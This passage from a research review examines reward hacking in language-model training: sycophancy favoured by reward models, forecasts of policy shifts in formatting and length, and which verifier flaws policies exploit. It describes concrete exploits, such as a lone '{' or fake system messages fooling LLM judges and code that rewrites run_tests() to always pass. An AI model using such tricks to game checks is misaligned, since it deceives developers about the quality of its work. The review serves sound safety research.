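Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap is positive in practice. Their prompts included a question followed by the user's wrong guess, such as asking whether muscle can turn into fat and guessing that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with open reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

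Style may explain part of the gap. The researchers used one set of instructions to produce agreement and another to produce corrections, so the two sets of answers could also differ in tone or length. They acknowledge that a reward model might score the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone rather than for the agreement.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different policy. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the rest. This is partly expected, because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. But they had measured the gap on answers that another language model was instructed to write, so the result shows that the measurement carries over to answers a policy writes on its own.

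As in strong reinforcement learning, a few extremely high-scoring answers can reverse the trend as n grows. In an invented example, half of a policy's answers agree with the user and score 1. Most corrections score 0, but one in 20 is excellent and scores 2. Agreeing answers therefore average 1, while corrections average 0.1.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance that the pick agrees with the user |
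|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 64 | 20% |

A set of four answers usually contains no excellent correction, so an agreeing answer wins, but a set of 64 usually contains at least one. A developer who tested only small values of n would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about large ones.

A published PPO version of the same policy was more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts, even though most prompts had a negative gap, which would favour less sycophancy. The overall effect depends on the size of each gap, how often the policy already agrees, and how many prompts have positive or negative gaps. Shapira and colleagues didn't train the PPO version, so its behaviour can't be tied directly to the gaps they measured.

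So far, features that a reward model over-weights have often, but not always, become more common in the policy's answers, and the increase has not been proportional to the reward model's preference. Predicting the change also requires knowing how often the policy already produces the feature and how well answers containing it score for other reasons.

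## Can a policy's shift be forecast from the reward model before training?

Scoring a sample of a policy's own answers before training can forecast much of its shift. Wang and colleagues changed how much a reward model favoured headers, lists and two other features, then forecast how six policies would respond. Their better method predicted the right direction in all 20 cases where its forecasts agreed across the policies, and it explained 82% of the shifts in formatting and length. A forecast of which changes would cause the most reward hacking was accurate for about 30 steps, but the ranking had reversed by step 200.

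### Same accuracy, different policies

The experiment builds on an earlier one by mostly the same team. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the economic term "rent" for proxy reward that a more trusted judge doesn't confirm:

$$\rho = z_p - z_g$$

$z_p$ is the proxy reward and $z_g$ is the average score from two larger gold reward models, with all scores on a common scale. If training raises the proxy reward by 1 point and the gold reward by 0.6, then 40% of the proxy gain is rent.

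They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models built on Qwen and on Llama. The Qwen reward model learned more from the same data, so they trained it on fewer pairs so that both had a pairwise accuracy of 79.8%. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was rent. The gold reward levelled off but hardly fell.

They then asked each policy about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and put 300 ordinary factual questions to it.

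| Policy | Reward model | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Policies trained with the Llama reward model typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Pairwise accuracy did not indicate this difference.

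The reward models' scores were a better predictor, but an incomplete one. On the untrained policies' answers, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two equally on Qwen's answers. On Llama's answers, it scored invented details 0.56 higher, yet training made them much rarer. The comparison probably left out the option that this reward model scored highest, which was to deflect the question.

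Neither reward model gave much of a bonus or penalty for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and training barely changed how often the policies agreed.

Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when both models were Qwen, but for at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Eight rules for deleting features such as formatting, disclaimers and repeated sentences together explained only 6% to 30%. A forecast based on a list of removable features could therefore miss most of the reward hacking.

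### Changing what a reward model favours

For the later experiment, Wang and colleagues needed reward models that differed in known ways. They worked with four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. A program can delete each feature separately, which let them measure how much its removal changes the reward. In one example, an answer has four bold phrases and two list items. Either the bold or the list markers can be deleted without affecting the other, and deleting both leaves three short paragraphs.

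To change a price, they retrained the reward model on its original 3,000 preference pairs and about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs consisted of an answer and the same answer without one feature. The rest had one random sentence deleted, to keep the value of ordinary content steady. Each label was a probability:

$$\sigma(\Delta + \delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+\delta)}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the original reward model's score for the full answer minus its score for the shortened one, and $\delta$ is the intended change in that difference. Suppose the original model scores an answer 0.5 points higher with its headers than without them. With $\delta$ at 0, the label is a 62% probability that the version with headers is better. Setting $\delta$ to 4 raises this to 99%, and setting it to −4 lowers it to 3%.

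The placebo was a reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order, but with $\delta$ set to 0 throughout, so it learned to copy the original reward model's judgments. Comparing each edited reward model with the placebo separates the effect of the edits from the effect of retraining.

Four features, each set high or low, give 16 possible combinations. The researchers trained the eight with an even number of high settings. Each feature is high in four of these and low in the other four, and within each group of four, every other feature is high in two and low in two. This fractional factorial design makes it possible to separate the features' individual effects, but not to distinguish some of their interactions. For example, an interaction between headers and list markers looks the same as one between summaries and resource lists.

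The team intended the edits to raise or lower the effect of headers on the reward model's score by 4 raw points, but on the policies' answers the effect changed by only about 1 to 2 points. All the forecasts used the measured changes.

The six starting policies were Qwen models already trained for 600 steps with the original reward model. Each was trained for 50 more steps with the placebo, then continued in nine separate runs, one with the placebo and eight with the edited reward models, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before any of these runs began, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored them with all the reward models and finalized their forecasts.

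### Covariance against prices

One forecast uses the covariance between a feature and the change in score:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \cdot \overline{\text{Cov}}(f_k,\; r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

Here $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in one answer and $s_k$ is its average over the policy's answers. The bar means that the covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged, and $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. The other forecast uses only the price changes $\Delta p$:

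$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\Sigma\,\Delta p$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together among answers to the same prompt. If answers with many headers also tend to have many list markers, a higher reward for headers should increase both. The two forecasts agree when the change in score is only the sum of the changes in reward for the listed features.

| Result | Covariance | Prices |
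|---|---|---|
| Correct directions, steps 20–30 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct directions, steps 160–200 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Shift explained, steps 20–30 | 81% | 58% |
| Shift explained, steps 160–200 | 82% | 50% |
| Headers and bold only, steps 160–200 | 71% | 87% |
| List markers only, steps 160–200 | 91% | 66% |
| Length only, steps 160–200 | 84% | 7% |

The direction of a shift is fairly easy to predict, because a reward model that gives more points for lists will usually lead to more lists. The two methods differ in how well they predict the sizes of the shifts. The percentages measure how much better each forecast did than assuming no change, which is a low bar. The researchers also fitted $\kappa$ for each feature after seeing the results, so the 82% shows that the covariance predicted the relative sizes of the shifts across edits, but not that anyone could have predicted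 their absolute sizes from the reward models alone.

The table leaves out two edits that raised the reward for summaries and lowered the reward for headers. Answers in those runs grew until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded such runs. Including them would have widened the gap, with covariance explaining 83% and the rewards for each feature explaining 15%.

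### Why prices missed the growth in length

A program can't delete length and keep everything else, so there is no counterfactual estimate of how much the reward model rewards length. The counterfactual forecast can therefore predict longer answers only if the listed features tend to appear in longer answers. But all six edits made answers longer than the placebo did, including one that lowered the estimated rewards for headers, list markers and summaries. For that edit, the counterfactual forecast predicted that length would fall by 0.47 standard deviations, and the covariance forecast predicted that it would rise by 0.62. It actually rose by 1.28.

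Retraining had changed more rewards than intended. Wang and colleagues suggest that raising the reward for headers also raised the reward for the longer answers that contained them. The reward for an ordinary sentence rose too, by up to 0.45 standard deviations. Including this change increased the share explained by the rewards from 50% to 73%. The covariance result stayed at 82% because it already reflected the change.

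Forecasts based on the average reward for each feature also fail when a reward model doesn't value features separately. In the deletion test, removing all the formatting lowered the score by 0.485 standard deviations, 0.283 more than the separate deletions combined. When an answer already has a dozen headers, one more adds less than the average suggests. The researchers therefore also tried a forecast based on the effect of removing a single header or marker, but it explained only 55% of the shifts. Length seems to have been the bigger problem.

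The gold reward models make the deletion results harder to interpret. Their scores fell by 0.313 when headers and bold were deleted, compared with 0.174 for the proxy, but by only 0.216 when all formatting was deleted. Testing only headers and bold would suggest that the proxy undervalued them, while testing all formatting together would suggest that it overvalued formatting.

### Real upgrades and another algorithm

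Developers more often replace a reward model with a better one than change how much it rewards a single feature. In a test of such replacements, three of the six starting policies each either continued with the original reward model or switched to one of three stronger ones. Two of the stronger models were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000.

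This time the forecast used the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs, so it involved no fitting to the new results. The covariance predicted all seven stable directions correctly and explained 66% of the shifts. With $\kappa$ fitted to the new runs, the covariance explained 77% and prices only 30%. The weakest result was for headers, which increased about 3.5 times as much as forecast under the Llama upgrade.

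All three upgrades led to more formatting and longer answers, but also to a higher gold reward and less rent. More headers and longer answers are therefore not enough to show that a policy is hacking its reward.

The team also repeated the original experiment with GRPO. Because GRPO divides scores by their spread, the team did the same before computing the covariance. The resulting forecast got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the shifts, compared with 55% for prices.

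### The effect of the KL penalty

In theory, a policy that reaches its optimum under a KL penalty $\beta$ should have $\kappa = 1/\beta$, or 200 in these runs. The fitted values were 41 to 49, so using the theoretical value would have overestimated the shifts about fourfold.

Wang and colleagues penalized headers and list markers more heavily, training three policies for 400 steps at each of three penalty levels. They estimated how much formatting each policy would eventually add and how quickly it would reach that amount.

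| KL penalty $\beta$ | Extra formatting elements per answer, eventually | Added per step, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.137 |

The penalty made little difference to the early speed of the increase. Quadrupling it should have cut the eventual increase to a quarter, but the increase only fell by about half. The results fit a model in which something else in training acts like an additional penalty of 0.0065. In a later test, this additional penalty was 0.0029 after the set penalty was raised and zero after it was lowered, so developers can't rely on a fixed correction.

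### Forecasting reward hacking

The same method can forecast rent if $\rho$ replaces the feature. Each row of the table is one edit, and all results are relative to the placebo. The forecasts are unscaled, so only their sign and order matter.

| Prices raised | Prices lowered | Forecast | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | List markers | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
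| Headers, resource lists | List markers, summaries | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | None | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, list markers | Summaries | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | Headers, list markers, summaries | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| List markers, resource lists | Headers, summaries | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

The forecast ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the early results and −0.77 with the late ones. The edit that looked best at first ended up with the most rent. A 30-step trial run would have been just as misleading, because the early results also had a correlation of −0.77 with the late ones. Nearly all of the late change came from a lower gold reward, so the answers had got worse as scored by the gold models.

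With only six edits, a correlation at least as strong as −0.77, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. But the ranking also reversed in a replication that equalised the spread of the reward models' scores (−0.60) and again under GRPO (−0.83). These runs used the same six edits, so they show that the reversal repeats for those edits but not how common it would be for others.

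The real upgrades ranked in the order the team had forecast. By step 200, rent had fallen most with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs and least with the Llama model. Three upgrades would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that upgrades in general are safe from reversals. The forecasts of direction are more convincing, since all nine were right for both rent and gold reward.

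Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how far each policy moved. Policies moved furthest after edits that lowered the reward for headers, which were already common in their answers. By step 200, the number of headers had fallen two to three times as much as forecast. Edits that moved the policy further also tended to leave more rent (correlation 0.89 in the main runs). None of the real upgrades lowered the reward for headers, which would explain why their order held.

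The researchers developed this account after seeing the results, and a follow-up test supported only part of it. They compared a price cut with an equal price rise, using three policies and three KL penalties. The policy moved further after the cut in all nine comparisons, but the gold reward did not fall correspondingly. The account also does not explain the fourth edit in the table, which raised the price of headers but still produced the second-largest increase in rent.

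The follow-up showed how a forecast goes out of date. When the researchers recomputed the covariance on answers from step 400, the incentive to remove formatting after the reward change had doubled at one KL penalty and changed sign at another. They recommend repeating the calculation at checkpoints during training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) independently supports the covariance rule as a description of single updates. It uses the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait as its covariance with $\omega$, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. In GRPO training runs on GSM8K, the estimated changes in a model's internal features had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. But $\omega$ is known only after the update, so the paper describes the method as accounting rather than forecasting. Wang and colleagues instead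 use the change in score, which is available in advance but can't show how later updates will change the policy's answers.

The forecast predicted changes in rent well for a different kind of edit. In the rent paper, Wang and colleagues had tried 13 changes to the reward, including length penalties and random audits that replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and penalized answers with too much rent. They later calculated what the covariance would have forecast. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the changes in rent at step 100, but only 0.40 with the changes in gold reward. They already knew the outcomes, though the calculation had nothing to tune. The weaker result for gold reward matters because less rent doesn't guarantee better answers. One length penalty lowered the policy's win rate against its starting point from 66.6% to 60.4%.

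### Previewing a policy from existing ones

A covariance forecast covers only the features that someone thought to measure. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, build a preview of the whole policy by combining policies that developers have already trained from the same starting model with other rewards. (*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) and *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also make predictions before training, but from fine-tuning data instead of a reward.)

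If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, and each old policy is the optimum for its own reward under the same KL penalty, the new optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{init}} \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{init}}}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on reward $k$. Suppose one policy makes an answer four times as likely as the starting model does, and another makes it nine times as likely. With weights of one half, the combined policy makes it $\sqrt{4} \times \sqrt{9} = 6$ times as likely, before rescaling. In practice, PoEM combines the policies one token at a time. To find the weights for an unfamiliar reward, it scores a small sample of answers and fits those scores to the probability changes in the existing policies.

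Hamidieh and colleagues tested this mostly on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For three mixtures of rewards for correct mathematics and short answers, the preview's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. They also previewed training against an 8-billion-parameter reward model by combining policies trained with five smaller reward models from the same family. This preview matched the gain in reward and was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. A preview that instead combined nine policies trained on other developers' reward models achieved only 60% of the gain.

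A coverage score shows when to trust a preview. It measures how much of the variation in the new reward the existing policies can reproduce on a sample of answers. A preview failed badly if it achieved less than half the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. In 50 tests on rewards that the method hadn't used, this happened to 3 of the 23 previews with higher coverage and 15 of the 27 with lower coverage.

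Forecasts based on samples from the starting policy can miss rare exploits. Wang and colleagues sampled 3,200 answers from each starting policy, and a behaviour that appears in one answer in 10,000 would be missing from such a sample 73% of the time. A high enough reward could still make that behaviour common during training. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the coverage score, which can stay high when the sample contains no example of the exploit. They haven't tested whether PoEM predicts such failures.

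## Why are some flaws exploited and others ignored?

A policy can only exploit a flaw that its own answers trigger. It usually first exploits a flaw that it triggers fairly often and that the judge often rewards, which may not be the judge's worst flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two rates for each pattern before training. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited its judge, it began with the pattern that had the highest product. Only six of those runs began with the pattern that the judge accepted most often.

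The judges in these experiments are language models that accept or reject an answer to a math problem by comparing it with the correct answer. Many accept some text that contains no answer, such as a lone "{".

### False-positive rate, propensity and exposure

A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern is the share of problems on which it accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Lyu and colleagues measured this rate on 471 problems. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, which they estimated from 4,000 samples. The product of the two is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of times per step that the policy is rewarded for the pattern.

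In one run, the policy wrote "{" in 2.46% of its answers, and the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems. With 256 answers per step, the exposure was

$$256 \times 0.0246 \times 0.69 \approx 4.3$$

The policy exploited "{" first, even though the judge wrongly accepted another pattern more often, on 86% of problems. The policy wrote that other pattern in only 0.66% of its answers, so the pattern's exposure was 1.5.

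### Fourteen patterns at three doses

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever wrote answers that fitted any of the study's 14 patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers did. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step on average.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every pattern appeared once at each level. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

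The study used seven judges. Four core judges ranged from very easy to very hard to fool, and the other three were used to test whether the results carried over. The core judges account for 24 of the 36 main runs, since each was used to train all three versions of the policy on both hard and easy problems. Another nine runs used the other three judges on hard problems, and the remaining three were control runs using a policy with no planted patterns.

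Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
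| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy | Cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

Here, AUROC (or ROC AUC) is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate has a high AUROC because there are many patterns that judges almost never accept, and these are easy to rule out. It is much worse at predicting which of the patterns a judge does accept will be exploited. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

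The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. They also don't show that a simple product is the best formula, because weighting propensity anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 times as heavily as the false-positive rate would also have identified all 12 patterns.

The evidence that a higher dose causes exploitation is weaker. In the core runs, the policy exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. This trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), partly because the policy exploited only four of the 14 patterns in those runs.

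### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Static accuracy is how accurately a judge grades a fixed set of the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong. Lyu and colleagues tested whether judges with lower static accuracy were more open to exploitation. This prediction had an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

A judge with higher static accuracy can still be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. Its static accuracy is 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Ordinary answers rarely consist of a single bracket, so accuracy on them doesn't reflect this flaw.

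The 0.379 figure probably makes accuracy look more misleading than it is, because it also seems to reflect differences between hard and easy problems. Using a single overall accuracy for each judge gives an AUROC of about 0.54, which is still close to chance.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had fine-tuned that judge and found the same reversal with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B. In their training runs, a set of rules checked each answer first, and the judge assessed only those the rules rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised in this difficult group from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while a more trusted score from GPT-4o fell. The policy had started writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. At its best checkpoint, it averaged 55.6%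 on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original judge and 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges directly on 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. The original judge accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. These rates gave little reason to expect that the policy would exploit only the fine-tuned judge, and even less to expect that it would do so partly with gibberish.

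Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge's weaknesses. The results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that exploitation depends more specifically on which texts the policy happens to write, because training reinforces those exact texts. A category's average can hide large differences between texts. The two judges were only six points apart on empty symbols in general, but 50 points apart on "{". Nobody measured how often the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote each text before training, so this explanation is plausible for those runs but not established.

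Probing and training results were consistent for xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. In probing, it accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six main categories. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout.

### Hard problems

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The untrained policy solved the hard problems about 17% of the time and the easy ones about 76% of the time.

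GRPO's way of comparing answers explains much of the difference. It measures how many standard deviations each reward lies above the average for its group, here eight answers. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer's advantage is only 0.54. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones. Training therefore reinforced an accepted "{" about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

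The policy also gets a negative advantage each time the judge rejects the pattern. On average, a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. If it accepts 21% of all answers, as it might on hard problems, the pattern does much better than average and spreads. If it accepts 64% of all answers, the pattern does slightly worse than average and training makes it rarer. The policy never exploited some patterns on easy problems, even though their exposures were as high as 9.4.

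Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score, where $\hat p$ is the propensity and $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts:

$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

This score had an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs and identified all 12 of the first exploited patterns. It equals the covariance between the pattern and the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation, so it is closely related to the covariance forecasts of formatting and length.

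The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain some of the gap. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Without a monitor, all runs on hard problems led to reward hacking, compared with 60% of those on easy problems, where it also began later.

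Difficulty can also affect cheating for reasons unrelated to GRPO. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often as puzzles such as Wordle got harder, even though no training took place. Difficulty can also make cheating harder to carry out, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Countdown-Code* is why they found less cheating on LeetCode programming problems than on an easier set.

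### Ten predictions recorded in advance

The main runs helped to shape the theory, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten more before training began.

Four of these runs repeated earlier ones but automatically rejected one pattern, to imitate a developer fixing a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, barely above the 26% of all answers that it accepted, so the policy had little to gain from using it. The policy first exploited the pattern ranked third by exposure instead. Two of the four runs rejected the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. In those runs, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than it had the original.

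The other six runs used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Each of the three pairings had two runs, and the table gives the first.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
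| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | Unsupported claim to be correct | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| | Opening phrase with no answer | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. The false-positive rate was wrong for the first two pairings, and propensity was wrong for the third. But the researchers deliberately chose clear cases. They trained a policy only if its top exposure was at least 2.5 and at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped an earlier pairing because the predictions were too close to call. So the results provide little evidence of how well exposure would separate two patterns with similar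 values.

Lyu and colleagues also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly proportional to one over the exposure, as one would expect if a pattern needs a fairly fixed number of rewards before it takes off. Before exploitation began, each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The formula fitted to those runs was

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x$$

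where $t$ is the step and $x$ is the exposure per step. For an exposure of 4.3 it gives step 62, with a 90% range from 33 to 117, and the policy actually began exploiting "{" at step 40. All six runs fell inside their ranges, but all six also started earlier than the central estimate.

### When another pattern takes over

Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but the policy may not keep exploiting it. In three of the four runs where the second planted pattern had the higher false-positive rate, the policy later switched to it.

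In the run with "{", the judge at first accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both "{" and the opening phrase did better than average, and "{" spread faster because the policy wrote it more often. Once most answers were "{", the judge accepted about 69% of a typical group, and "{" no longer had an advantage over the average. The opening phrase still had one, because the judge accepted it 86% of the time. The policy began exploiting the phrase at step 50, and by step 300 the phrase had replaced "{".

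A pattern can only take over if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, but the policy had stopped producing the second, so the first one stayed. In six of the main, masked and two-pattern runs, the policy later exploited another pattern, which always had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A developer trying to predict which pattern a long run will end up exploiting should therefore look at false-positive rates as well as exposure.

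### Why the starting policy can't date the onset of hacking

The timing formula comes from runs with the same learning rate and the same number of answers per step. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied what happens when such settings change. They trained Qwen models on LeetCode problems and told them that a function called run_tests() would check their code. The models could get full reward by writing a version of that function that always passed. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the models cheated in at least half of their answers.

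A policy that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. For the same starting policy, the timing also varied widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem could lead to an earlier onset, which fits the exposure idea because the policy gets more chances per step to find the exploit.

Training on easy problems first also tended to make cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with cheating. In a second set of runs, the most common bad answers at the start were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the example tests. Code with the expected outputs written in was much rarer then, but it eventually took over.

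Researchers built a simulator to predict the onset of cheating during training. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a cheating answer or anything else. At every step, it draws simulated answers and updates these chances using effects learned from real training runs, so cheating on one problem can make cheating on others more likely. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings.

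| Method | Error in the predicted median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on one of the eight combinations, probably because the share of hacked answers never reached half and the researchers then recorded the final step as the onset. Without that combination, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator is useful for comparing training plans, but it needs earlier runs in which a smaller model found the same exploit on the same problems, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

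Exposure is also hard to measure for rare exploits. A pattern missing from all 4,000 samples could still have an exposure of up to 0.19. By the timing formula, the policy would begin exploiting such a pattern after about 1,560 steps, far beyond the 300 that Lyu and colleagues tested. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a related check, which compares the estimated rate of hacking with the total number of answers in a run. Very low rates are hard to estimate because a huge number of different texts can produce the same hack.

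### Beyond planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested a single small policy with known patterns, and they planted most of these at rates well above those at which the policy would have written them. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspected that rarity was also why hacking did not occur in two CHERRL settings. Real fine-tuning data can contain small amounts of cheating, but the effects vary. Gupta and Joshi report that when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of examples contained cheating, two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four hacked little or not at all.

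The training had no KL penalty. Adding one with $\beta$ at 0.04 might delay exploitation but would be unlikely to remove the incentive for it. A policy that went from answering "{" 2.46% of the time to always answering "{" would have a KL divergence of about 3.7. The penalty would then subtract 0.15 points per answer, while the judge would award 0.69.

Exposure also doesn't measure whether the same wrong answer works on many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the answers it rewarded were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem. When it accepted the same one on every problem, the average ended at 16%, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times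 as high, the average rose by 60 percentage points.

The false-positive rate per problem was the same in both cases. But the network uses the same weights for every problem, so when a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, the network becomes less likely to give it on others. Giving each problem its own weights removed the effect. Exposure may overstate the danger of a judge's mistake about one particular number, because that mistake can't be reused across problems the way a text such as "{" can.

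A judge that checks mathematics answers accepts or rejects each one, while a reward model trained on preferences gives a score. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to a bulleted list's false-positive rate is how far answers with lists score above the policy's average on the same prompt. Lists can also appear in good answers, unlike a lone "{", which never solves the problem.

Egashira and colleagues tested how much a flaw's link to answer quality matters by training OLMo with checkers that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. They first measured whether answers containing each phrase were better or worse than average. When a phrase was common and appeared mostly in worse answers, performance collapsed. Common phrases that appeared mostly in better answers usually made performance level off too early. Rarer phrases found in better answers could still spread, because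 training reinforced them along with correct work. Rarer phrases found in worse answers died out and did no harm.

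## Does removing a known inconsistency stop reward hacking?

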